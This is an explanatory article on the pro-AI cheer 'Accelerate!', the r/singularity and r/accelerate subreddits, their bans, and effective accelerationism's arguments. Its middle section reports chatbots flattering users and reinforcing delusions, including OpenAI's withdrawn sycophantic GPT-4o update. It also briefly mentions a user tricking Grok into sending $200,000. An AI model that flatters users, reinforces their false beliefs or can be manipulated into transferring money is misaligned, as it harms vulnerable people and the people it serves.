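# "Accelerate!": the pro-AI cheer and the r/accelerate subreddit

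## What does "Accelerate!" mean on r/singularity and X?

"Accelerate!" is a cheer for faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Enthusiasts write it on X, formerly Twitter, and on r/singularity, a large forum on Reddit. They use it to declare a side, more like a chant at a football match than a command, since hardly any of them can give orders to an AI laboratory. It is unknown who first used it this way.

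Reddit is made up of many thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and a name that begins with "r/". Users post, comment, and vote posts up or down, and the votes largely decide what others see. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules, delete posts and ban people. A subreddit's mood therefore depends on who votes and whom the moderators ban. The number of users on r/singularity grew greatly after 2022. The smaller r/accelerate, set up as a pro-AI alternative, relies instead on its moderators to shape its mood.

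### The singularity and its forum

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The word comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that a graphed equation has a singularity where it goes towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The equations for a black hole do this at its centre. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann applying the word to technology. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the loose sense that has survived, "a point where our models break".

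The usual route to that point is an "intelligence explosion". In this scenario, an AI becomes as good as its makers at designing AI and designs a somewhat better successor. The successor is also a better designer, and each round goes faster than the one before. The process ends in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The same review also covers objections. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that the explosion is far from inevitable. In his view, claims of ever faster growth assume an agreed measure of intelligence, and it is not obvious why growth should take off at the human level. Critics also found too little scientific rigour in the forecasts of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a mass audience.

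Parts of this have since moved from futurism into policy disputes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), a long commentary on that summer's arguments about AI, reprints a post in which the policy analyst Samuel Hammond warns that several US companies are on the verge of automating the whole cycle of AI research and development. The people who worry most about such a loop tend not to use the word "singularity". According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, writers have used it inconsistently, and researchers who work on making AI do what people intend have mostly dropped it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, still uses it. Horsfall's podcast episode *Unpacking Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" Post* quotes the opening of Altman's essay, where he declares humanity "past the event horizon". The phrase extends the original metaphor, since an event horizon is the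 boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns.

r/singularity dates from 29 January 2008, according to meme.com's *The Singularity*. In 2024 its moderators described it as a community for the "intelligent understanding" of the moment when AI overtakes people. They predicted that this would happen soon and said people should take deliberate action to make sure it benefits humanity. That call for deliberate action is in tension with a cheer for speed, because a member could cite it to support safety research, or even a slowdown, and still be on topic. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collected the latest 500 posts from each of eleven subreddits. It included r/singularity, alongside r/Buddhism, r/islam and r/spirituality, as a place for speculative questions about "technological and existential transformation".

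r/singularity is also very big. Notifier's directory page *Subreddits Similar To* showed 3,809,357 members in January 2026, and The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* showed roughly 4.0 million by November. These counts include everyone who has joined, many of whom never post or comment.

### Spellings and insults

XLR8 is general slang for "accelerate", which is what the letters and number sound like when read aloud. It has no special tie to AI. Slang.net's *Xlr8* explains it as a quick way to tell someone to go faster, in a car or on foot.

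"Acc", short for "accelerationism", carries more associations. It caught on through "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a pro-technology movement. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, and Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces its ideas to the philosopher Nick Land. Supporters began adding the tag to their profiles. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes them as a surprisingly mixed group that included founders of small software companies and people on the far right. Others then borrowed the ending for different purposes. Horsfall speaks as a "d/acc", a defensive accelerationist, who is delighted by what AI tools let one person do but worried that companies are racing ahead without adequate safety measures. Without a prefix,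 "acc" shows only that the writer wants technology to advance.

The enthusiasts have three main names for people who do not join in.

A "doomer" thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. The term is usually derogatory, and it is now used well beyond the forums. In September 2026 a Swedish business site ran the headline *Reddit-grundaren har tröttnat på AI-doomers* ("Reddit's founder has had enough of AI doomers"). The article (Stenlund, 2026) reports a milder position. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, thinks the debate gets stuck on exaggerated scenarios and political point-scoring, but he also thinks the technology industry has explained the real risks badly. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, dismisses the predictions of disaster as the latest in a long line of prophesied apocalypses, more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy. That may explain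 why such stories appeal to people, but it doesn't show that this particular forecast is wrong, and neither does calling somebody a doomer.

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", someone who wants technology slowed. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, a blog post from October 2023, calls it derogatory slang of the e/acc community and acknowledges that most decels would not describe themselves that way. By July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed the term with a neutral definition and an example from the technology press. The example undercuts the insult, because its "decels" had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause on the most capable systems but still wanted to build new AI more carefully.

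People on the forums often use the two words interchangeably, though one concerns a forecast and the other a policy. People with very different forecasts signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which appeared in the summer of 2026 and asks for preparations so that AI development could be slowed later. One signer, Drake Thomas, is a doomer by most definitions but works at Anthropic, one of the companies accelerating AI. Mowshowitz quotes Thomas as putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at something like 40%. Dean Ball, who also signed, is not a doomer. Ball expects things to go extraordinarily well given "even moderate prudence", and wants a temporary slowdown to a pace that would still be faster than today's.

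"Luddite" is the oldest of the three. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Users on r/singularity tend to apply the word to people who dislike AI products, especially artists. In the spring of 2024, for example, one user asked whether the luddites would stop being mad if a start-up paid royalties to the people whose work had trained its image generator.

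### What people use the cheer for

Enthusiasts use the cheer for several purposes. Each post quoted below comes from the kind of occasion when they use it, though none of the posts uses the word as a cheer.

The simplest meaning of "Accelerate!" is applause. On 1 January 2026 a user of r/singularity presented a new training technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a "New Year Gift", and another looked forward to a year of advances in AI, robotics, space travel and longevity research. Such enthusiasm can fade within weeks. At the same turn of the year a third user complained that new models impress at first, become everyone's main tool and then seem to get lazier, and wondered whether the companies were quietly cutting costs or people had just got used to the models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks Reddit sentiment around 35 model releases, and its title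 describes a similar cycle. It is a better guide to customers than to believers in the singularity, since 85.8% of the posts it counts about OpenAI come from r/ChatGPT and 86.1% of those about Anthropic come from r/ClaudeAI. The forums devoted to Claude, Anthropic's model, were more negative about Anthropic's models than other forums were.

People also use the cheer to dismiss safety warnings and calls for a pause, as they did in the row over the Pacing the Frontier letter in August 2026. One X user, Augmented Fifth, compared the situation to 19 December, when school is out and the presents are already under the tree, and said that telling the children to wait until February "is not going to fly". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, tried to separate pausing from pacing, which impatient users treat as the same thing. He compared pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting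 a rocket engine to a car doing 65 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the rocket engine off. Senator Bernie Sanders did demand a pause when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

"Accelerate!" would answer both Eth and Sanders, which is its weakness as a reply, because it doesn't specify what AI should go faster than. Mowshowitz argues that most signers of the letter want AI to go at least as fast as their opponents do, because what the opponents consider "fast" is rather slow by the standards of an intelligence explosion. On that reading, much of the quarrel is about what people expect to happen if nobody intervenes, which a one-word cheer can't express.

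People also want AI to advance faster because they hope for relief, above all from illness. On 26 August 2025, *Afternoon AI Roundup (08/26)*, an automated digest of AI forums, ranked an r/singularity thread second among the day's most popular discussions. The thread was about a gene therapy that University College London was developing in the hope of completely curing epilepsy and schizophrenia, and its headline did not mention AI. For many readers of the forum, the singularity means the time when such cures arrive, and "faster" means "while it can still help me". Some wishes are smaller. In 2024, a user who took too many photographs and kept buying hard drives to avoid deleting any hoped that a future AI would sort them and perhaps rebuild the memories around them.

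Some of the cheering is a joke. In the spring of 2026, users passed around a mock projection in which Anthropic's revenue reached 100% of the world's economic output in 21 months. *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, published in The Lurk Report, a newsletter about the forum, argues that the joke worked because it exaggerated something people already feared. Cheering such a chart can be sincere, sarcastic or a bit of both, and an outsider often can't tell which. The accelerationists invite this ambiguity. The name of their best-known account, for example, is a pun on Jeff Bezos.

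### How the forum's mood changed

According to the Hive Index, r/singularity gained 42,000 members in 2021. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, the subreddit gained 1.6 million members in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. About 85% of its current members joined in those two years. It gained 342,000 in 2025, less than a fifth of the 2024 gain, and 223,000 in the first eleven months of 2026.

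The newcomers' effect on the forum's mood is much harder to establish. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) measured the tone of Reddit comments about AI and found that r/singularity leaned positive, as did r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT. Technology forums as a group were more optimistic than others and also more polarised. But this is a single measurement, taken while the influx was still under way. Without a second measurement by the same method, nobody can say whether opinion on the forum has soured since, or by how much.

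According to regulars in the forum's tenth annual New Year prediction thread, for 2026, the debate had shifted from whether generative AI was real progress to what it could do in practice. Enthusiasts were also correcting one another. On 31 December 2025, a user rebutted a rumour that, in the previous two weeks, AI had solved a batch of Erdős problems, a famous collection of open questions in mathematics.

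The Lurk Report's survey of a month in the spring of 2026 is the fullest picture of what came next, though it is one writer's reading. Robots drew the most attention, with 26 posts, more than 48,000 upvotes and more than 8,700 comments. Users reacted most to a robot that had beaten the human time for a half-marathon. They also loved how Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas moved in an acrobatics display, but they wanted to see it do something useful, and one user suggested laundry. In other threads, users discussed AI-made films, textbook pages that perhaps nobody had checked, and a user who had tricked the chatbot Grok into sending $200,000. The newsletter's author thought the old division into "accelerationists versus skeptics" no longer fitted, because people now argued over what counted as evidence.

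Money was the other big subject. Earlier forum talk had often treated a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, as the answer to mass unemployment. By 2026 some users thought it didn't address the real problem. One wrote that it "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and wanted broad collective ownership of companies. The automated *r/singularity 24h High-Signal Summary* (2026) for 7 April reports a debate about what a society with superintelligence would owe its members, and a popular thread on a claimed hundredfold cut in AI's energy use. Its 12 April edition lists OpenAI's ideas for going beyond a basic income, and an argument over how reliable Claude was. A person can want AI to arrive quickly and still worry about who will own it, so these threads are not evidence that the forum had turned against AI.

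In January 2026, a rival subreddit with 125 members advertised itself as the pro-AI alternative to r/singularity and several other technology forums, which it called "overpopulated". It did not admit decels or neutrals. Its complaint came from a very small group of people who had already left. r/accelerate, the "pro-artificial intelligence" community whose bans 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported, has had more success with the same complaint.

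## What is r/accelerate, and whom does it exclude?

r/accelerate is a subreddit for people who already agree that AI should advance faster, and it appears to keep out anyone who wants AI slowed. In 2025 its moderators were also banning a very different group, users who believed that a chatbot had helped them create a god or become one.

### Origins and size

Latin Times (2025) describes r/accelerate as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity and r/futurology, a subreddit about the future. The article doesn't name a founder or give a founding date, but the forum was running by mid-2025, when its moderators had banned more than 100 people for a single reason.

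Comments on r/singularity leaned positive about AI when researchers measured them in 2023, so "sceptical" is a strange word for the subreddit. But someone who joined before ChatGPT could easily have found the many newcomers too doubtful.

The size of r/accelerate is unclear because Notifier's January 2026 list of forums similar to r/singularity omits their names, and two entries could be r/accelerate. One is the 125-member forum that bars "decels or neutrals" and lists r/futurology and r/singularity among the forums it is meant to replace. The other has 30,911 members. Its description begins by excluding "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs", then calls the forum "Techno-Accelerationist" and an "AI Maximalist Epistemic Community".

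The 30,911-member forum is more likely to be r/accelerate, because a forum with 125 members in January 2026 is unlikely to have banned over 100 people for a single kind of post by the middle of 2025. The smaller forum's description closely matches what Latin Times reports about r/accelerate's purpose, but its founders could have copied that description from the larger forum, whose moderators could have since rewritten their own. Still, 125 may be an old count of r/accelerate that the directory never updated.

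If the larger figure is correct, r/accelerate had about one member for every 123 on r/singularity. A single count can't show how fast r/accelerate has grown.

### The rule against decels

Both descriptions say decels are banned, so the doubt about which forum is which leaves r/accelerate's size less certain than its main rule. Hardly anyone would accept the label "decel", so moderators have to decide whom it fits. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* presumes the word is a play on "incel".

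The larger forum excludes people for what they advocate rather than what they expect to happen. Dean Ball, the optimist who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, would probably be excluded for wanting a temporary slowdown. Someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks any pause would make things worse might be allowed in, if the moderators didn't regard such gloom as "anti-AI". The smaller forum also bars neutrals, so it keeps out people who haven't made up their minds.

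Moderators have wide freedom to set rules like these. Under Reddit's content policy, the company's staff enforce the site-wide rules and leave each community's own rules to its moderators. Users must also follow the rules of the communities they take part in and not interfere in others. But moderators have little research to guide them. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits and noted that moderators find it hard to base such choices on data.

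A user banned from a public subreddit can still read it but can't post or comment there. The ban applies only to that subreddit, so someone banned from r/accelerate for proposing a pause can still propose it on r/singularity.

### The bans over chatbot delusions

The second ground for a ban is posting things that sound delusional. In mid-2025 a moderator of r/accelerate announced that the team had been quietly banning "a bunch of schizoposters", internet slang for people who post such things, 404 Media reported. These users thought they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god". The moderator reported "over 100" bans and an "uptick" that month. According to Latin Times, some of the users said they had unlocked "spiritual truths" or developed a "recursive AI".

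These people were as enthusiastic about AI as anyone could be, and the moderators of a pro-AI forum threw them out.

The moderator blamed the chatbots as well as the users. He or she called large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for gushing flattery). The moderator thought that some people are already unstable, and that their belief grows with every exchange because the chatbot agrees with whatever they tell it. The moderator also thought there were far more such people than anyone realised.

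The forum called them "Neural Howlround" posters. Howlround is the howl of a loudspeaker whose sound goes back into its own microphone. The longer phrase comes from an unreviewed paper by an independent researcher. Drake (2025), in *‘Neural howlround’ in large language models*, describes a fault inside the software. Drake suggests that an AI system may process the same standing instructions again with every message, and that each pass may give more weight to the answers it already favours. After enough passes the system treats all new information as support for them. Drake writes the process as

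P(Oₜ | Iₜ) → P(Oₜ₊₁ | Iₜ₊₁) + α f(Wₘₐₓ)

Here P(Oₜ | Iₜ) is the probability of an output O given an input I at step t. Wₘₐₓ is the output with the most weight so far, f measures how much reinforcement it has built up, and α sets the strength of the effect. The formula makes the output that already has the most weight more likely. It is only a sketch, since nothing in it stops the probability from rising above 1. The idea came from Drake's own use of AI systems.

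Drake compares the stuck model with human confirmation bias and, more controversially, with traits of autism. But the paper is about a malfunction in models, and the moderators applied its term, "howlround", to the users they banned. Watters also extends the term in *The Machinery of Feedback*, taking up a commenter's suggestion to use it for what flattering chatbots do to people, who hear their own ideas come back "validated, regurgitated, magnified, distorted". That describes the banned users better than Drake's theory does, and it doesn't depend on the theory being true.

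The evidence for the flattery itself was better. OpenAI had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admitted that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health.

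The cause was partly in the training. A model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes, in combination, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

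The dates make it unlikely that this update explains most of the bans. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April and finished about a day later. Delusional posts started attracting attention in early May, and the moderator's announcement came after that. Some users may have talked to the flattering version during those few days and posted about it afterwards. But a delusion can take longer than that to develop, and ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot involved. Michigan Public (2026) describes a group where people share such experiences, including some who had unsettling encounters with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. One member, James, recalled getting "dopamine from every prompt" while believing that the chatbot was a digital god.

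What the moderator's count measures is also unclear. The moderators judged the hundred or so users by their posts, and nobody examined them. Some may have been joking, role-playing or advertising a spiritual project of their own. The count is a record of bans. It isn't a clinical finding, and it doesn't show that chatbots caused the beliefs. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Morrin points out that people had delusions about radios, satellites and implanted chips long before chatbots. Morrin thinks AI differs because it responds and can reinforce a belief, however outlandish.

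Even so, other writers soon cited the r/accelerate figure as a sign of a wider trend. Good Internet's *One flew over Latent Space* mentions it alongside stories in Rolling Stone and the New York Times. But its author was "only somewhat convinced" that the problem was as widespread as the headlines suggested, because such headlines attract clicks.

OpenAI has since estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, Michigan Public reports. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had in spring 2025, that would be about 350,000 people. Many of them might have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, but among that many people, it isn't surprising that a hundred turned up on a forum for AI enthusiasts.

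### Is it an echo chamber?

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own opinions repeated and so become more certain of them. A forum that bans people for advocating the opposite view is likely to be called one.

The rule also makes the forum's agreement worthless as evidence. If a tenth of the members read about an alarming failure and decided that AI should slow down, the moderators could ban those who said so, and nobody would see that those who kept quiet or left had changed their minds. The forum would look as united as before, whether or not faster AI was a good idea.

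The moderators' explanation of the delusions can also be applied to the subreddit. They thought it unhealthy for people to talk to something that always agrees, and OpenAI traced part of the problem to a thumbs-up button. Reddit has an upvote button, and the rule removes the users most likely to withhold an upvote from a post cheering for speed. The comparison has limits, because members can still disagree about whether a new model is any good or when superintelligence will arrive. The moderator who called chatbots "glazing-machines" was also criticizing AI companies' products.

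The case for the rule is that people who share a premise can't get far if they have to defend it to every newcomer. Members of a vegan cooking forum don't want to argue about eating meat under every recipe, and a person with epilepsy who opens a thread about a possible cure may not want to read a hundred replies on whether AI should exist. The exclusion does little harm to the people it affects, who can argue in r/singularity and most of the rest of Reddit. If r/accelerate is the larger of the two forums in the directory, the rule is in the first line of its description, so people can read it before they join.

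This is a good defence of a place to share news and enthusiasm, but a weaker defence of a forum that calls itself an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts with shared values and standards of evidence. Whether AI should go faster depends partly on facts, such as how dangerous the next systems will be and whether anyone can control them. People who want a slowdown have the strongest motive to look for mistakes in the optimistic answers. A forum without them will be slower to find those mistakes unless its members regularly read opposing views elsewhere, and no study has measured whether they do.

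### Hostility in forums that take sides

The closest thing to a measurement comes from other forums. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the subreddits oppose AI, four support it, and two are mixed forums for arguing about it. The other four, r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence (the forum's own spelling) and r/singularity, are for general discussion.

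The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader would probably leave the discussion. Three of them labelled 766 posts by hand. The team then tested ten automatic methods against those labels and used the best one, the language model GPT-5.4-mini, to label the rest. It missed 24 of the 112 posts that the researchers had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. The model read only the titles and text of posts, so the study leaves out comments, where much of the arguing on Reddit takes place.

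In the forums devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. In the pro-AI forums, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose or criticise AI, while in the general forums 67.5% attacked AI systems and companies. One post in the pro-AI forums, in the study's paraphrase, called AI's opponents and critics "clueless fools" who didn't understand how much manual control goes into AI images.

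This doesn't support the idea that r/singularity had become hostile to AI enthusiasts, at least in its posts. However, the study gives no separate rate for r/singularity, and the main complaint was that too many people there held the wrong opinions, which they could express politely.

r/accelerate isn't among the 25 subreddits, or even among the 74 candidates that Zhang and colleagues considered. They searched Reddit for phrases such as "AI art theft", "ban AI" and "clanker", an insult for robots. Such searches are better at finding quarrels about art and scraped data than a forum about the singularity.

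The pro-AI forums in the study are mostly about art as well. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94.3% of their posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic. The rate in the other three forums together was 9.8%, although that comes from only 820 posts. The high overall rate for pro-AI forums, 35.6%, therefore mostly reflects one large forum where people defend AI-generated pictures. r/accelerate could resemble that forum, the other three, or none of them. The finding about targets is a somewhat better guide. If r/accelerate has a problem with hostility, the most likely targets are the people its members already insult as "decels".

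The study also can't show whether excluding opponents makes a forum more toxic. In the two mixed forums, which let both sides in, 24.7% of posts were toxic, with the attacks split about evenly between the two camps. That rate was lower than in the pro-AI and anti-AI forums, but the differences between the three types weren't statistically significant when each subreddit counted as one observation.

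Moderation also affects which posts researchers can measure. Zhang and colleagues dropped every post marked as removed or deleted before their analysis. These were about 31% of posts from the general forums but only 8% from the forums devoted to the conflict. Users delete their own posts for many reasons, and moderators remove plenty of spam, but some of the general forums' apparent civility may be due to moderators removing rude posts.

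Banning the other side is common in this conflict. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 a user of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Zhang and colleagues recommend that platforms review bans based on membership. A ban for advocating a slowdown is milder because it depends on something the person wrote.

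## How does the cheer differ from effective accelerationism?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a theory of why civilisation should grow as fast as it can, combined with free-market politics. The cheer expresses only a wish for faster AI. The two share slang, enemies and some supporters, but a forum user can cheer for every new model without having heard of the theory.

### From a joke to a movement

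E/acc grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter in 2022. In a later chat, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, recalled talking with Beff Jezos at three or four in the morning in front of perhaps five to twenty people. They made fun of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause human extinction. A friend came up with a name that played on EA's, which bayeslord called a "joke label". The founders were busy and kept their early posts short and cryptic, which also gave critics less to attack.

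Know Your Meme dates the first references to effective accelerationism to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when the founders took credit on Twitter for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". In December 2023, partly by comparing voice recordings, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. Verdon said in an interview later that month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that he had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record.

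### The argument from thermodynamics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they posted that July. The argument starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight does on Earth, the matter can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
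2. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Living things do this well, and more of them do more of it. Evolution is therefore a special case of the same tendency, and intelligence is a faster way for life to find resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources tend to go to the ones that are useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
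5. People should help this process along, towards a "technocapital singularity", instead of slowing it down.

The word "exponentially" in step 2 goes back to a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that a process releases into its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The more entropy a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards. For example, billiard balls warm the cloth slightly as they slow down, and nobody has ever seen the cloth cool down and push them back.

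England extended the relation to compare two possible outcomes of a process. All else being equal, the outcome that dissipates more energy along the way is more likely. But the equation also includes the internal energy of each outcome and the chance that each will reverse, which usually differ between outcomes and which nobody can calculate for anything as complicated as a planet. Discussing a simulation of 25 reacting chemicals, England told Quanta Magazine that the theory doesn't guarantee any particular structure will appear.

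So the physics supports much less than the argument requires. Mercury takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth and turns it into heat without any life. England's theory may not apply to the universe as a whole, because it is about systems that receive energy from outside.

Entropy would also be a strange goal. A civilisation that wanted as much of it as possible should throw all its matter into a black hole, which would create far more entropy than living things could produce from the same matter. In a later podcast interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (July 2026), Verdon instead measured progress by how much energy a system uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. That is a more attractive goal, but Crooks's relation gives no reason to choose it. The relation applies equally to a library fire, which produces plenty of entropy and is practically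 impossible to reverse.

### Does it follow that people should accelerate?

Even if the physics were right, step 5 wouldn't follow, because a claim about what tends to happen doesn't show what ought to happen. A commenter on the *Notes*, which refer to following the "will of the universe", made this point by imagining a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back for younger living things.

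Verdon replied, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, that thermodynamics is like gravity because people have to obey it even if they don't believe in it. But gravity doesn't need a movement to support it. If acceleration is inevitable, there is no reason to argue with the decels. If the decels can stop it, people have a choice that the law of physics doesn't determine. Verdon himself told Fridman that civilisation is "not on stiff rails".

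He also appeals to "hyperstition", the idea that beliefs about the future help to bring it about. On this view pessimism is dangerous and optimism is useful, which is why he set out to make optimism go viral. This justifies a movement better than the appeal to gravity does, but it also implies that the future depends partly on what people decide to do, so physics can't have already determined it.

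The best defence is to state the moral premise openly. Verdon did so when he called it his "core thesis" that the process which produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going". Another speaker in the 2023 chat gave the obvious reason to think so: most people who ever lived were miserable, many starved or died in childbirth, and technology changed that. This is an ordinary argument about human welfare that doesn't need thermodynamics, and many people who write "Accelerate!" would recognise it. It doesn't settle whether the process would still be good if it stopped benefiting humans.

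### Markets and Marc Andreessen

The founders' trust in markets rests on another borrowed result, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form, it says that

dw̄/dt = Var(w)

where w is the fitness of each member of a population and w̄ is the average. The more the members differ in fitness, the faster the average rises. The *Notes* apply this to companies, technologies and cultures. Free markets allow many different experiments, while regulation makes everyone more alike and so slows adaptation. Central planners also work with incomplete information and models that are too simple, and corruption at the top can damage the whole system.

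In the 2023 chat, Verdon used Covid as an example. China had one national policy, while American states tried different ones and, in his opinion, sooner found the best compromise between economic growth and "appeasing worried people". He did not mention deaths in this comparison.

Long before e/acc, economists made a good case for trying many experiments instead of following one plan. But Fisher's theorem describes a population that survives the failure of some of its members. When a company goes bankrupt, its competitors carry on and may learn from it. People who fear extinction think one failed experiment with superintelligence could kill everybody, leaving no one to adapt. Verdon accepted in the chat that more variance means "more potential for downside", but he thought the upside was worth it.

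In the same conversation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a much plainer account that didn't mention entropy. He thought society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over who gets what. His answer was to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he looks forward to 50 billion people and the settlement of other planets. The Financial Times, among others, took it as a statement of e/acc's views. Andreessen and another well-known investor, Garry Tan, also put "e/acc" in their social media profiles. Their support gave the movement money and status it had lacked when it was a few people chatting at 4 a.m.

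### Older and newer kinds of "acc"

Accelerationism is older than e/acc, and some people who already knew it were unimpressed by e/acc. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) called e/acc "rubbish" and a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". The central figure in the older movement is Nick Land, a British philosopher. According to a Wired summary quoted in emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything*, Land wanted in the 1990s to free capitalism from political restraints and welcomed the social destruction this would bring. Twitter later had left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" accelerationists. The *Notes* credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but their tone is far more cheerful than his.

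Violent white supremacists also call themselves accelerationists, because they want to hasten the collapse of society. Someone who knows only that meaning may find a subreddit called r/accelerate alarming.

The newer, defensive variant, d/acc, comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Verdon described it to Fridman as an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. A d/acc supporter such as Horsfall can think the AI companies' safety measures are too weak, while Verdon complains of too many regulations. Readers can therefore no longer tell from "acc" at the end of a name whether someone wants more rules for AI or fewer.

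### The cheer and e/acc compared

E/acc's founders have stated its positions in texts and interviews, although its supporters don't have to agree with them. The cheer has no founding text. The description of the forums below is based on individual threads and is closer to an impression.

On the forums, "accelerate" means speeding up AI and whatever AI might bring, such as a cure for epilepsy. E/acc has broader aims, and one of its early posts, which Fridman read out, lists four: more energy, growth in population and the economy, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and travel to other planets and stars. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a writer who has adopted the label, adds biotechnology, cryptocurrency and uploading minds to computers.

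The cheer and effective accelerationism differ more in their reasons. Someone hoping for a cure wants less suffering. Verdon told Manifold that suffering isn't "an objective thing" from a physicist's point of view, and he prefers to measure progress in energy because it is hard to game. But energy is easily wasted, for example by heating an empty house, so using more of it doesn't always mean progress.

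The cheer and effective accelerationism also differ over who should benefit. Someone hoping for a cure wants it for themselves or someone they love. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future full of thinking machines could count as a success. Some r/singularity users probably agree, since the forum has always attracted people who want to merge with machines.

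The clearest political difference is over redistribution. Verdon would rather leave money with billionaires than give it to the government, because he thinks billionaires have proved that they can invest it well. The r/singularity threads on basic income and collective ownership show that enthusiasts there can favor redistribution without anyone finding it odd, but not how many of the people who cheer favor it.

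Verdon has a definite position on extinction. He thinks that dwelling on doom makes it more likely, that competing AIs will keep one another in check, and that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He also told Fridman that he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. A person who writes "Accelerate!" may think the risk of extinction is tiny, may think it's worth taking, or may not have thought about it.

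Neither the cheer nor e/acc has formal membership. Verdon answers people who call e/acc a cult by saying that it has no organisation and that anyone who dislikes part of it is free to start a rival version. r/accelerate uses e/acc's vocabulary but is stricter about dissent, because it bans decels.

The two overlap mainly in vocabulary, with "decel" and "doomer" as standard insults in both. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticizes another e/acc slogan, "accelerate or die", for presenting a political choice as inevitable. On X, where e/acc began, the same person may well use the cheer and have "e/acc" in their profile, though nobody has counted how many people do both.

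### E/acc in 2026

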